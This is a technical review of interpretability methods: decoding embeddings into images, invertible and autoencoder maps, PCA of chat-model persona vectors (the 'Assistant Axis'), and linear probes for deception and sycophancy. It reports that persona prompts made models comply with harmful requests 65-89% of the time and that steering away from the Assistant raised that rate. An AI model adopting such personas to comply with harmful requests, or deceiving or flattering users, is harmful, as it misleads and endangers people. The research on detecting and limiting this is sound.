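A diffusion decoder produces a convincing picture even when the embedding contains little information. This problem is well documented in research that reconstructs what people saw from brain scans, often with the same kind of decoder. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) found that the diffusion models in two such methods could not faithfully recover pictures even from the pictures' own features. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of the field, describes how the output drifts towards a typical picture of some category as the brain signal weakens, but looks just as realistic. Researchers have even obtained convincing reconstructions from randomised brain data by generating many samples and keeping the best.

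Similarly, a decoder could make a direction seem to encode more than it does. Suppose a direction adds only a beard, and most bearded people in the decoder's training photographs are older men. The decoded face may also gain wrinkles, although nothing about wrinkles changed in the embedding.

A decoder can also fail to show information that an embedding contains. When Bordes and colleagues gave RCDM the embeddings of street scenes drawn in flat colours, one for each type of object, it reconstructed the scenes badly. They then trained a second decoder on pictures of this kind, with the same frozen encoder, and it reconstructed them almost exactly, so the embeddings already contained the information needed.

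A decoder has to fill in more missing detail when the embedding comes from a deeper layer. According to *Generation as Reverse Encoding* (2026), deeper layers retain meaning but lose appearance and spatial detail. Its method, RevFlow, works back through the encoder one segment at a time and generates pixels only after reaching a shallow layer that still contains this detail.

One check is to decode some unedited embeddings first. If the results don't match the original pictures in the respects that matter, pictures decoded from edited embeddings can't be trusted either. A second check is to encode the decoder's output again and compare the result with the original embedding. In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) did this for decoders of three image classifiers, using feature maps, which keep a separate vector for each region of the picture. The cosine similarity between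 the original and re-encoded maps was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and higher for two newer networks, ConvNeXt (0.61) and SwinV2 (0.57).

When the decoder received only the average of the regional vectors, the similarity fell to between 0.09 and 0.18. This is partly because the measure compares images region by region, and averaging removes information about location. But the classifier's top answer also matched the original in only 18 to 23% of cases, compared with 63 to 81% for full maps. RCDM did much better on its own test with averaged vectors, so the result seems to depend a good deal on the decoder and the measure.

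Passing the re-encoding check does not prove that a picture is right. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) discusses reconstructions made from CLIP features predicted from brain scans. When CLIP was used to match each reconstruction to one of two originals, the match was correct about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The pixel correlation between reconstructions and originals was close to chance. Asperti's paintings show another way to pass the check, because invisible changes may account for most of the movement in the embedding.

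At each generation step, the method in *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model* (Shirahama, 2025) estimates the finished image, encodes it, and steers the diffusion model to bring the image's embedding closer to the desired one. It needs no decoder trained for the particular encoder, but because it steers toward a matching embedding, a close match at the end is not an independent test of the image.

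Neukirch and colleagues ran ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt on pictures decoded from SwinV2's feature maps. ResNet-50's top answer matched its answer for the original picture 77% of the time and ConvNeXt's 79%, close to the 81% for SwinV2 itself. The decoded pictures therefore contained features that other networks recognise too.

Decoding with several noise seeds, or different starting noises, helps separate a direction's effect from chance. To display a concept, Neukirch and colleagues reduced its strength in the feature map to a quarter and decoded the original and altered maps with the same five seeds. For each pixel, they took the median difference over the five pairs, which removes changes that appear with only one or two seeds. In photographs of the indigo bunting, a small blue bird, the three concepts they tried corresponded to the sky and background, the bird's head and breast, and the branches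 and leaves. Reducing a concept worked better than strengthening it, perhaps because stronger features exceeded anything in the decoder's training data. Using several seeds can't remove errors that the decoder introduces with every seed, such as the wrinkles that come with the beard.

Comparing with random directions can expose some of these tendencies. Härkönen and colleagues included this control, but the published comparisons for DiDAE are with other editing methods. Because one can calculate a step that flips a linear classifier's prediction along nearly any direction, the flip rates alone do not show how much better the SVD components are than random ones.

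## Nonlinear maps with an inverse: invertible networks and autoencoders

The edits described so far all move an embedding along one fixed direction. This suits a concept that follows a straight line, but not one that follows a curve. The days of the week follow a curve in Llama's activations, where the step from Wednesday to Thursday points in a different direction from the step from Saturday to Sunday. Here, a researcher can train a nonlinear map from embeddings to a code in which the concept is a single number, change that number, and map the code back.

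### Directions that depend on the starting point

Suppose a two-dimensional embedding is e = (r cos θ, r sin θ), where the angle θ represents the day and the radius r how strongly the text refers to it. The code is (r, θ). A small increase in θ moves the embedding in the direction

∂e/∂θ = (−r sin θ, r cos θ),

which is (0, r) at θ = 0 and (−r, 0) a quarter of the way round. This vector is a column of the inverse map's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the embedding's coordinates with respect to the entries of the code. It is the writing direction for θ at that point. The matching reading direction is a row of the forward map's Jacobian, (−sin θ, cos θ)/r, and the inner product of the two is 1. A linear map has the same Jacobian everywhere, which gives back the fixed reading and writing directions of ICA.

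A Jacobian column is accurate only for small steps. Neighbouring days are about 51 degrees, or 0.90 radians, apart. Starting at (1, 0) and adding 0.90 times the local writing direction (0, 1) gives (1, 0.90), which is well outside the circle and only 42 degrees round from the starting point. Raising θ by 51 degrees and mapping the code back gives (0.62, 0.78), where the next day lies.

The code may also have fewer entries than the data have dimensions. Vastola, Gershman and Rajan (2025), in *A Variational Manifold Embedding Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, fit the map from code to data directly. Their objective is higher when the map sends codes to places where data are dense. A second term, ½ log det(JᵀJ), where J is the map's Jacobian, keeps the map from sending every code to the densest point. On artificial clusters centred along a circle or a sine wave, a one-entry code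 followed the curve through the clusters. If the codes and the data are both Gaussian, the best map is PCA.

### An invertible network on top of a frozen one

Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, trained a network T that turns a frozen network's embedding e into a code c = T(e) of the same length and has an exact inverse. T consists of blocks, each of which splits its input into halves h₁ and h₂ and computes

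h₁′ = h₁ · s₁(h₂) + t₁(h₂), then h₂′ = h₂ · s₂(h₁′) + t₂(h₁′),

where s₁, t₁, s₂ and t₂ are small neural networks. To undo a block, one first computes h₂ = (h₂′ − t₂(h₁′))/s₂(h₁′), and then h₁ = (h₁′ − t₁(h₂))/s₁(h₂). The small networks run forwards in both cases, so they need no inverses of their own, as long as s₁ and s₂ never output zero. Esser and colleagues stacked 12 blocks for embeddings of 64 or 256 numbers and 6 for embeddings of 2,048, and shuffled the coordinates between blocks.

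Because T loses no information, an unedited code maps back to the original embedding, so the rest of the frozen network computes what it did before. A diffusion decoder cannot guarantee exact recovery of the embedding.

T divides the code into groups of coordinates called factors, one for each concept, plus a residual factor for everything else. Pairs of images define the concepts. To define "animal species", for example, one collects pairs of photographs that show the same species but differ in other ways. Let a and b be the codes of such a pair, and F the factor for the concept they share. The model assumes that every coordinate of a and b follows a standard Gaussian, that a and b have a correlation of 0.9 in factor F, and that they are independent in all other factors. Apart from constants, the loss for a pair is then

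½‖a‖² + ½ Σ‖bₖ‖² + ‖b_F − 0.9a_F‖²/0.38 − log|det T′(e_a)| − log|det T′(e_b)|,

where the sum covers all factors k except F, T′ is the Jacobian of T, and e_a and e_b are the two embeddings. The third term pushes whatever the two images share into factor F. The determinants keep T from reducing the loss by shrinking all embeddings to nearly the same code.

Suitable pairs can be hard to find, so Esser and colleagues also made some artificially. A user supplies two sketches that differ in one respect, such as round and angular outlines, and a style-transfer program redraws each training image in both styles. The two versions differ in the chosen concept and agree in the rest, so training on them reverses the assumption about which factors correlate.

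The number of coordinates a factor receives depends on how strongly the paired embeddings correlate. In an autoencoder's 64-number embedding of handwritten digits in random colours, the digit received 12 coordinates and the colour received 19. In the embedding of a digit classifier, whose task doesn't depend on colour, the digit received 22 and the colour received 11.

To edit an embedding, one computes its code, changes one factor, applies the inverse of T and runs the rest of the frozen network. Esser and colleagues combined the species factor from one animal photograph with the remaining factors from a second. The decoded picture showed the first animal's species with the second animal's gaze direction. On fashion photographs, they transferred clothing from one person to another and kept the pose.

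They made the same kind of edit to find out which concepts a classifier uses. They took an image's code, moved one factor at random in small steps while keeping the others fixed, and recorded the classifier's output. The digit classifier, which was about 97% accurate, changed its answer when the digit factor moved but hardly reacted to the colour factor. A ResNet-50 trained on animal faces was insensitive to a greyscale factor but often changed its answer when they altered the roundness of contours. These are proper interventions, but the experiments compare factors only with one another. The digit factor is also larger, with 22 coordinates against 11, and a control with random groups of coordinates would have shown how much of the classifier's reaction comes from that difference.

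### What an embedding leaves out

An invertible map can rearrange only the information that the embedding contains. Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, extended the method to show what a network discards. They first trained an ordinary autoencoder on images, whose code m retains most of what is visible. They then trained an invertible network t that takes the frozen network's embedding e as a second input and computes

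v = t(m | e).

Training pushes v towards a standard Gaussian for every value of e, so that v contains only the information in m that is missing from e. To see what is missing, we can hold e fixed, draw several random values of v, recover m from e and each v, and decode each m into a picture. Features that differ between the pictures are those that e does not determine. The same is true of pictures that a diffusion decoder generates from the same e with different starting noise.

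Rombach and colleagues applied this to several layers of FaceNet, a face-recognition network, with 250 samples for each of 100 photographs. The variation between samples grew roughly exponentially with depth. Pose varied more in deeper layers, which is desirable in a network that recognises people from any angle, but glasses stayed in place at every layer. The researchers then changed six attributes of a face, one at a time, and measured how far FaceNet's embedding moved. Gender and glasses moved it most. Both results suggest that FaceNet encodes glasses as part of a person's identity and may fail to recognise someone who has just put on a pair.

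Researchers can also hold v fixed while changing e. Rombach and colleagues altered a photograph of a Siamese cat so slightly that a person would hardly notice, yet ResNet-101 classified it as a mountain lion. They combined v from the original photograph with the embedding of the altered one and decoded the result. The decoded picture gradually became more like a mountain lion as they used embeddings from deeper layers. In another experiment, they decoded embeddings of small patches of animal fur. Embeddings from a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs decoded to whole animals of the right class. Those from a ResNet-50 trained on artistically restyled photographs, in which texture is not a reliable guide to class, did not.

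As with diffusion decoders, a picture can look natural without matching the original. AlexNet's class probabilities contain little information about the original picture, yet the method turned them into pictures with a Fréchet inception distance of 27.4 (lower is more realistic), compared with 352.6 for an earlier technique. The method also cannot show any detail that the autoencoder drops.

### Shorter codes and inexact inverses

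An exactly invertible network needs as many outputs as inputs, so it can't summarise a 768-dimensional embedding in ten numbers. An autoencoder's encoder can compress the embedding into a short code c, but its decoder D recovers only an approximate embedding D(c). To change the code to c* while keeping the information that c omits, a researcher can add D(c*) − D(c) to the original embedding.

A linear autoencoder finds the same subspace as PCA, but minimizing reconstruction error does not determine the axes within it. *PCAE* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) restates the classic result that, if the columns of U are the leading principal axes, the encoder QUᵀ and the decoder UQ⁻¹ give the best linear reconstruction for every invertible matrix Q. Nonlinear autoencoders have this freedom and more, and their code entries have no natural order.

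Zhan and colleagues use two penalties to restore an order to the code entries. One multiplies the variance of each entry by a weight that grows from the first entry to the last, which pushes variance towards the early entries. The other requires straight-line distances between codes to match distances along the curved surface on which the data lie. For a linear map with perpendicular axes, they prove that the weighted variances alone give the principal components in order. The distance requirement excludes some shapes, such as the circle of weekdays, because straight-line distances cannot reproduce all the distances along a circle. Ranking by variance also brings back PCA's main weakness.

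UMAP, a popular method for visualising large datasets, instead links each data point to its nearest neighbours, then places the points in a few dimensions so that linked points stay close and others move apart. In *Parametric UMAP embeddings for representation and semi-supervised learning*, Sainburg, McInnes and Gentner (2020) trained a neural network to compute these positions, so that it can place new inputs too. They also trained a decoder to map positions back to data, and compared its reconstructions with those of PCA and an autoencoder.

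| Data | Code entries | PCA | Autoencoder | Parametric UMAP | UMAP and autoencoder trained together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2 | 55.7 | 36.9 | 37.4 | 36.0 |
| Handwritten digits | 64 | 9.0 | 1.6 | 31.3 | 2.7 |
| Clothing | 2 | 46.1 | 24.4 | 26.6 | 24.0 |
| Clothing | 64 | 10.4 | 5.4 | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Small photographs | 2 | 37.0 | 34.4 | 36.9 | 36.4 |
| Small photographs | 64 | 8.4 | 8.0 | 30.0 | 9.4 |
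| Birdsong | 2 | 8.2 | 16.3 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Birdsong | 64 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 2.8 |

(Mean squared error on new data, multiplied by 1,000.)

Parametric UMAP reconstructs three of the four datasets much better than PCA when the code has two entries, but with 64 entries its error is two to four times PCA's on all four. UMAP's training objective only keeps neighbours together, so extra entries add little that a decoder can use. Training the map and the decoder together removes most of this disadvantage. On birdsong, PCA with 64 entries is more accurate than even the autoencoder, so a nonlinear inverse is not always more accurate. All four datasets were pixels or sound spectra, and embeddings from a frozen network may have a simpler shape.

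### Why independence does not determine a nonlinear code

Esser and colleagues also trained T without any pairs. They used only the terms that make the code follow a standard Gaussian with independent coordinates,

½‖T(e)‖² − log|det T′(e)|,

averaged over all embeddings. They suggest that users can then look at the independent coordinates and work out what each one means. To test the code, they drew random Gaussian codes, applied the inverse of T and decoded the results. The pictures had a lower Fréchet inception distance than those of five earlier image generators on all four datasets, for example 20.2 on celebrity faces compared with 30.3 for the best of the five.

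This success doesn't determine the individual coordinates because Gaussian factors can be rotated freely, as in linear ICA. Rotating the output of T changes neither the length of any code nor the size of the determinant, so the loss and the quality of the generated pictures stay the same, even if the rotation mixes a coordinate for beards with one for smiles.

Linear ICA escapes this problem when the factors are not Gaussian. A nonlinear map does not, because it can change their distributions. Suppose the true factors s₁ and s₂ are independent and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. We can build a false pair from them in three steps, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian:

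1. Turn each factor into a Gaussian, g₁ = Φ⁻¹(s₁) and g₂ = Φ⁻¹(s₂).
2. Rotate by 45 degrees, g₁′ = (g₁ + g₂)/√2 and g₂′ = (g₁ − g₂)/√2.
3. Turn the results back into numbers between 0 and 1, s₁′ = Φ(g₁′) and s₂′ = Φ(g₂′).

The false factors are independent and have the same distribution as the true ones, but each depends on both true factors. The pair (0.9, 0.5) becomes (0.82, 0.82), and (0.5, 0.9) becomes (0.82, 0.18), so the first false factor has the same value for both inputs. Every step is reversible, so a decoder that undoes the steps reconstructs the embedding as well as before. Any other angle also works, even one that varies with the distance from the origin, so there are infinitely many false pairs. For factors with other continuous distributions, steps 1 and 3 use those factors' own distribution functions.

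Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that nonlinear ICA has this problem in general. In 2019 Locatello and colleagues proved a similar result for the autoencoders that researchers were then training to separate factors without labels. They also found, in a large set of experiments, that the random seed and the training settings often mattered more than the choice of method. A code learned this way can still have meaningful coordinates, but only because of the network's design, its starting point or luck.

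### Information that restores uniqueness

One remedy is to use an auxiliary variable, something known about each input that changes how the factors are distributed. Suppose we know whether each text is news or fiction, and two independent Gaussian factors have variances 1 and 4 in news and 4 and 1 in fiction. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two scores whose covariance is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5 in news and 1.5 in fiction. The rotated scores are therefore dependent within each kind of text, so requiring independence within each kind rules them out. Hyvärinen and others later proved versions of this for nonlinear maps. If the auxiliary variable takes enough values and affects the factors in sufficiently different ways, it determines the factors up to their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear rescaling of each. For recordings over time, the time of each observation can serve as the auxiliary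 variable.

Paired data can also help. In Esser and colleagues' model, two images that share only their colour have codes that are correlated only in the colour factor. A rotation that mixed colour with digit would spread the correlation over both factors and raise the loss, but a rotation within the colour factor would not. The pairs can thus determine which 11 coordinates of the classifier's code hold colour, but they give no reason to treat any single one of the 11 as representing redness. Rombach and colleagues accept that one cannot reliably discover meaningful factors without supervision, and they rely on pairs throughout.

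Another option is to restrict the map. If the true map from factors to embeddings preserves distances along the surface, as Zhan and colleagues require of their encoder, two valid codes can differ only by a shift, a rotation or a reflection. Linear ICA can then determine the rotation if its own conditions hold. Preserving distances is a strong assumption about the geometry of the embeddings, which a researcher would have to check.

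### A lower error with a worse code

Reconstruction error can't distinguish true factors from false ones, because both can reconstruct an embedding equally well. It can also favour the wrong method. Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026) constructed data in which it does, and worked out the behaviour mathematically, in *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*.

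Each data point is Gaussian noise in d dimensions plus two hidden factors, λ along a direction u and ν along a direction v. Rescaling along v makes the total variance there exactly 1, the same as in a direction that contains only noise. In the simulations, λ is a standard Gaussian, and ν is +√2 when |λ| > 0.67 and −√2 otherwise. So λ determines ν, but the two are uncorrelated because positive and negative values of λ are equally likely. The covariance matrix has extra variance along u but none along v, so PCA finds u but cannot find v, however much data it has.

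The autoencoder has a single weight vector w. Apart from scaling, it reconstructs x as w σ(wᵀx), where σ is a fixed function. If σ leaves its input unchanged, the autoencoder is linear and performs PCA. With a suitable nonlinear σ, such as the ReLU function, which sets negative inputs to zero, w also acquires a component along v. Once w overlaps with u, σ(wᵀx) depends on λ², and the average of λ²ν is about 1.21 rather than 0, so turning w towards v changes the loss. The hyperbolic tangent treats positive and negative inputs symmetrically and does not find v in these data, although it can when the factors are linked through λ³. Simulations with 2,000 dimensions agreed closely with the theory. Dependence between the factors violates ICA's assumption but makes v easier to find here. Earlier work on this kind of data showed that recovering v takes far more samples when λ and ν are independent.

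The linear autoencoder nevertheless has the lower reconstruction error, on both training data and new data. Whatever σ is, the reconstruction must lie on the line through w, and the closest point to x on that line is the ordinary linear projection, so no nonlinear function can improve on it. Conde Mendes and colleagues then used each trained w to predict whether x lies on the positive or the negative side along v. The linear autoencoder predicted no better than chance, while the nonlinear ones that had found v did clearly better, so a researcher who chose the model with the lowest test error would have missed the hidden factor. Among the nonlinear functions, ReLU also had a higher error than a smoother variant called ELU, but predicted better once there was enough data.

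With only one weight vector, the nonlinear autoencoder in this example finds a mixture of u and v rather than a separate reading direction for each. The guarantee that a linear autoencoder reconstructs better also depends on having a single unit. On handwritten digits, larger nonlinear autoencoders can have a much lower error than PCA.

### A code made of words

Natural language autoencoders use English text as the code. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a Claude model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The reconstructions recovered 60 to 80% of the variance. They also obtained directions by editing descriptions. In a description of an activation from a half-written couplet, they replaced "rabbit" and related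 words with "mouse" and corresponding words, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the original activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly less accurate, so the meaning of the text seems to carry most of the information. But training rewards reconstruction rather than truth, and the descriptions contain many false details, although their general themes are more reliable. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that a text identifies an activation, not that it describes the activation correctly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an example from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's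 descriptions were enough to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear classifiers were better at sorting the same activations into categories.

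## Principal components of the characters a language model can play

PCA did poorly on whole vocabularies because word vectors vary most in ways that have little to do with meaning. A language model's activations vary in even more ways, with the topic, grammar, neighbouring words and position in the text. A researcher interested in only one kind of variation can average out the others before running PCA. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) did this for the characters a chat model can play.

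By default, a chat model answers as a helpful AI assistant, a character that its developers establish in post-training, the later stages of training. A system prompt, an instruction at the start of the conversation, can make it answer as a pirate or a ghost instead. The study covered the chat models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

### Averaging responses into role vectors

The procedure was the same for each model:

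1. List 275 roles, from "reviewer" to "leviathan", and write five system prompts for each.
2. Under every prompt, have the model answer the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. This gives 1,200 responses per role.
3. Have a second language model judge whether each response plays the role fully, partly (still identifying as an AI) or not at all.
4. Average the activations at a middle layer over all the words of a role's fully played responses, and do the same for its partly played ones. Keep an average only if at least ten responses went into it.
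5. Subtract the mean of all these role vectors and run PCA on the result.

We can write the activation for one response as m + r + q + e, where m is common to all responses, r depends on the role, q depends on the question and e is everything else. Every role answers the same questions, so q has the same average for each role, and centring removes it along with m. Averaging each role's responses also shrinks e. Suppose the responses for a single role have a variance of 100 along some direction, while the true role averages have a variance of 1. Averaging 1,200 independent responses reduces the 100 to about 0.08, so most of the variance left for PCA along that direction comes from differences between roles.

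With ten responses it shrinks only to 10, and those responses may answer different questions than the responses for other roles do. With a minimum of ten responses, some role vectors could therefore be mostly noise.

Centring also removes whatever all the characters have in common. *Many Are My Names* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to compare the Assistant with four role-play characters in a Gemma model. At the earliest of three layers, all five characters shared 24 of the selected features. PCA on centred role vectors can't show such features, however much they affect the output.

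### The components in three models

After filtering, 377 to 463 role vectors remained per model, and a handful of components held most of their variance.

| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role vectors | 448 | 463 | 377 |
| Components holding 70% of the variance | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| Ends of the first component | bohemian, trickster / engineer, analyst | bohemian, wanderer / evaluator, examiner | ghost, hermit / interpreter, tutor |
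| Ends of the second | chef, bartender / synthesizer, theorist | swarm, hive / procrastinator, amateur | swarm, hive / teenager, amateur |
| Ends of the third | archaeologist, collector / teacher, tutor | caregiver, counselor / hacker, spy | idealist, survivor / robot, mathematician |

Lu and colleagues also found that the components of this space explain between 19.4% and 33.6% of the activation variance in ordinary chat, depending on the model. They measured this on 18,777 responses to prompts from a public collection of conversations. That is a large share for directions fitted to role-play, but not all of it is necessarily variation in character, because a change of topic can move activations along the same directions.

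Because activations in different models have different coordinates, the team compared components through the roles. In each model, they took the cosine similarity between each role's vector and a component, which gives one number per role, and then correlated these numbers between models. For the first component, the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. For the second, it was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between Gemma and either of them. For the third, it was only 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's component was almost unrelated to theirs.

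These figures compare components of the same rank. PCA can't reliably determine individual axes when their eigenvalues are nearly equal, so some of the disagreement may be in the axes rather than in the space they span.

The first component seems to measure how much a character resembles the Assistant. The position of the default Assistant's average activation is good evidence for this, because that activation was not among the vectors PCA analysed. When each component is scaled so that the lowest-scoring role is at 0 and the highest at 1, the Assistant lies 0.03 from one end of the first component and at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine.

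The procedure favours this result because a role can supply two vectors, one from full and one from partial role-play, which by definition differ in whether the model still identifies as an AI. Qwen's 463 vectors came from 275 roles, so at least 188 roles supplied both. The same calculation gives at least 102 roles for Llama. The input to PCA therefore contained many instances of roughly the contrast that the first component shows.

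### A difference of means instead of the first component

For most of their experiments, Lu and colleagues used a direction they called the Assistant Axis instead of the first component. They computed it by subtracting the average of the fully played role vectors from the average activation of the default Assistant. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 in all three models, so the angle between them was at most about 45 degrees, far smaller than is typical between random vectors.

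The first component is the direction in which the roles vary most, regardless of where the Assistant is, while the difference of means points from the centre of the roles to the Assistant. The roles may not vary most in the direction of the Assistant. They apparently did not in Llama 3.1 70B, an older model, where the first component did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles and the Assistant was not at either end of it. This is the main reason the team recommends the difference of means for other models.

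Another reason is that the earlier formula for estimating a writing direction gives exactly the difference between the two means when the score is 1 for the Assistant and 0 for other roles. The difference is therefore a natural vector for writing, though less suitable for reading.

To use labelled averages, the researcher has to know in advance which contrast matters. Here PCA suggested the contrast, and labelled averages then gave a more dependable direction for it.

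### What happens when the activations move

In the first steering test, Lu and colleagues gave the models roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer or debugger, and asked questions such as "What is your name?" Without steering, the models usually identified themselves as AI. Adding a vector that pointed away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to take on another identity. When told to be a debugger, Qwen normally gave its own name, but under steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with more than a decade of experience. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

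The second test used prompts that assign the model a character likely to comply with harmful requests. The models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time with these prompts, and at most 4.5% of the time with the question alone. Steering towards the Assistant reduced the rate significantly, and steering away raised it slightly. The reduction came mostly from the models giving harmless answers to the same questions. The main comparisons are with unsteered models and with the first component, rather than with random directions. But steering in opposite directions had opposite effects, which is hard to explain if the added vector merely disrupted the model.

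A constant push also changes answers that need no correction. The team therefore tried capping, which changes an activation h only when its score on the axis v is below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

If v has length 1 and the threshold is 5, the formula adds 3v when the score is 2 and nothing when the score is 6. Capping eight layers of Qwen and sixteen of Llama cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. The researchers chose these settings from many based on results on the same tests, so the figure is probably somewhat too high. Capping along the first component instead removed fewer harmful answers in both models.

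Some of this structure exists before post-training. When the team fed the instruct model's role-play responses to the base version of Gemma, which had received no post-training, its first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the instruct model. When the team added the Assistant Axis to base models completing sentences such as "My job is to", the continuations described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious calling.

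Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, tested whether the Assistant Axis also affects a model through its memory of its earlier replies. They took a long conversation in which Qwen had gradually come to present itself as conscious, and shifted the stored internal record of its replies by about 15% along the axis at sixteen layers, leaving the text unchanged. Asked ten times who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, while the edited model always called itself a language model. The effect is large, though this small experiment covered only one conversation.

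No comparable tests exist for the other components. Lu and colleagues named them by looking at the roles at each end and acknowledge that steering experiments would be needed to understand them, so these components remain candidate directions.

### How the list of inputs shapes the components

PCA ranks directions by variance, so changing the list of roles can change the components even if the network stays the same. Suppose each of 100 roles is either ordinary or fantastical and either warm or cold, and these two properties are scored −1 or +1 along perpendicular directions. If half the roles are warm but only ten are fantastical, warmth has a variance of about 1 and fantasy 0.36, so warmth comes first. A list with more fantastical roles and fewer warm ones could reverse the order.

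A slight imbalance in the list of roles can also mix the two properties. Suppose the list has 30 fantastical cold roles, 20 fantastical warm ones, 20 ordinary cold ones and 30 ordinary warm ones. The correlation between the properties is only 0.2, but the leading component runs halfway between them and holds 60% of the variance. Someone who inspected it would find cold, fantastical roles such as ghosts at one end and warm, ordinary roles such as neighbours at the other, and might conclude that the network treats the two properties as one.

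Principal components must be perpendicular to each other, which may be one reason the later ones are hard to name. In Gemma, engineers and analysts are at the Assistant end of the first component, while theorists and synthesizers are at one end of the second, which the team labels "systematic". If being systematic is part of being like the Assistant, the second component can capture only what the first leaves over.

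Lu and colleagues also replaced the roles with 240 traits, taking each trait's vector to be the difference between responses that expressed the trait and responses that suppressed it. The first component again had Assistant-like traits such as "conscientious" and "calm" at one end and "flippant" or "bitter" at the other. This supports the earlier result, since the traits had no division into full and partial role-play. The second and third components agreed much better between models than they had with roles, with every correlation at 0.70 or higher. How similar two models look therefore also depends on the list used.

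In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (September 2026), Geng, Abend and colleagues reported two main axes for 385 pairs of opposite traits in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5-7B. They had the model respond to everyday scenarios as fictional characters known for one trait or its opposite, and used the difference between the two average activations as the vector for that pair. The first principal component of these vectors explained 37% of the variance and separated traits such as knowledgeable and diligent from ignorant and lazy. The second explained 22% and separated warm and friendly from cold and unfriendly. Each later component explained less than 10%. Psychologists have long found the same two dimensions, competence and warmth, in people's impressions of one another.

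Geng and colleagues also compared the trait vectors with 77 million ratings of fictional characters on these traits, given by volunteers on a public website. For each pair of traits, they computed how similar the ratings were across characters and how similar the vectors were in the model. The two sets of 73,920 similarities correlated at 0.77, and at 0.71 after near-synonyms were removed. Rotating the axes would leave the similarities almost unchanged, so this result supports the trait vectors as a group more than it supports the individual components.

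The variance shares are less reliable, because the inventory contains near-repetitions such as "warm–cold", "friendly–unfriendly", "sunny–gloomy" and "grumpy–cheery", and each one adds variance along much the same direction. The order of traits within a pair can also matter if the researcher centres the vectors before PCA. Reversing a pair turns its vector h into −h. This leaves hhᵀ unchanged, so it does not affect PCA without centring, but it moves the mean, so the components of the centred vectors depend on which trait of each pair happens to come first.

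The competence axis resembles the conscientious-to-impulsive axis that Lu and colleagues found, and the two may largely coincide. Checking this would require running both lists through the same model. Geng and colleagues did not test whether their directions affect the model's behaviour.

### Waves from smooth data

PCA can also produce striking patterns that are not in the data. The best-documented case is the phantom oscillation, which Shinn described in 2023. Dyer and Kording (2023) explain in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* that PCA yields wave-shaped components when signals are smooth in time or space, or shifted relative to one another, even if no signal oscillates.

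A small example shows why. Arrange eight independent random numbers of variance 1 in a ring, and replace each by the sum of itself and its right-hand neighbour, divided by √2. The new numbers still have variance 1, but neighbours now have a covariance of 0.5. The covariance between two positions depends only on their distance round the ring, and the eigenvectors of any such matrix are waves. A wave that goes round the ring k times has the eigenvalue

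1 + cos(2πk/8).

The constant pattern (k = 0) therefore has variance 2. The variance is 1.71 for waves that go round once, 1 for those that go round twice and 0.29 for those that go round three times. It is 0 for the pattern that alternates between positive and negative. PCA on smoothed noise would return a series of waves, ordered from slow to fast.

The same thing can happen to component scores when the inputs lie along a continuum, such as years or temperatures, and nearby inputs have similar embeddings. Roles have no inherent order, so this artefact is less of a concern for role vectors. But if the roles varied gradually from consultant to ghost, the second component could separate the middle of the range from both ends without representing a second property. A plot of the second score against the first would then show an arch.

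*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) shows how to argue that a pattern is not a phantom wave. In a network trained on the properties of atomic nuclei, the embeddings of even and odd proton numbers differ along the leading components. Phantom waves have one frequency per component, with the slowest first. An even-odd split is the fastest possible alternation, so smoothness would push it to the last components, as the zero in the example illustrates.

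### Persona components as inputs to a probe

Linear classifiers ("probes") trained to detect deception in a model's activations often fail on new datasets because they have learned peculiarities of the training examples. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (May 2026), Mahadik and Skapars tested whether principal components of roles would help. They built vectors for eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, seven honest ones, such as a fact checker, and a default assistant, then ran PCA on the sixteen vectors. They did the same with sycophantic characters, who flatter or agree too readily, and blunt ones.

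The first component separated the two groups in both cases. This was to be expected with so few characters, chosen to be opposites, just as one would expect to find gender in ten pairs of gendered words. The more informative test used ten existing datasets, five for each behaviour. For each dataset, the researchers reduced every activation to its scores on three components, trained a probe on these scores, and tested it on other datasets. For most pairs of datasets, this probe did better than one trained on the full activations. When the training and test examples came from the same dataset, it sometimes did worse, presumably because it could no longer use features specific to that dataset.

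A probe with three inputs is far less able to fit such peculiarities than one with about 3,000, so almost any small set of directions might help somewhat. A particular set should therefore be compared with other small sets. Mahadik and Skapars compared an axis that combined deception with sycophancy against random directions and the datasets' own principal components. The evidence comes from two small Llama models, and some of the test sets contain only 22 to 40 examples.

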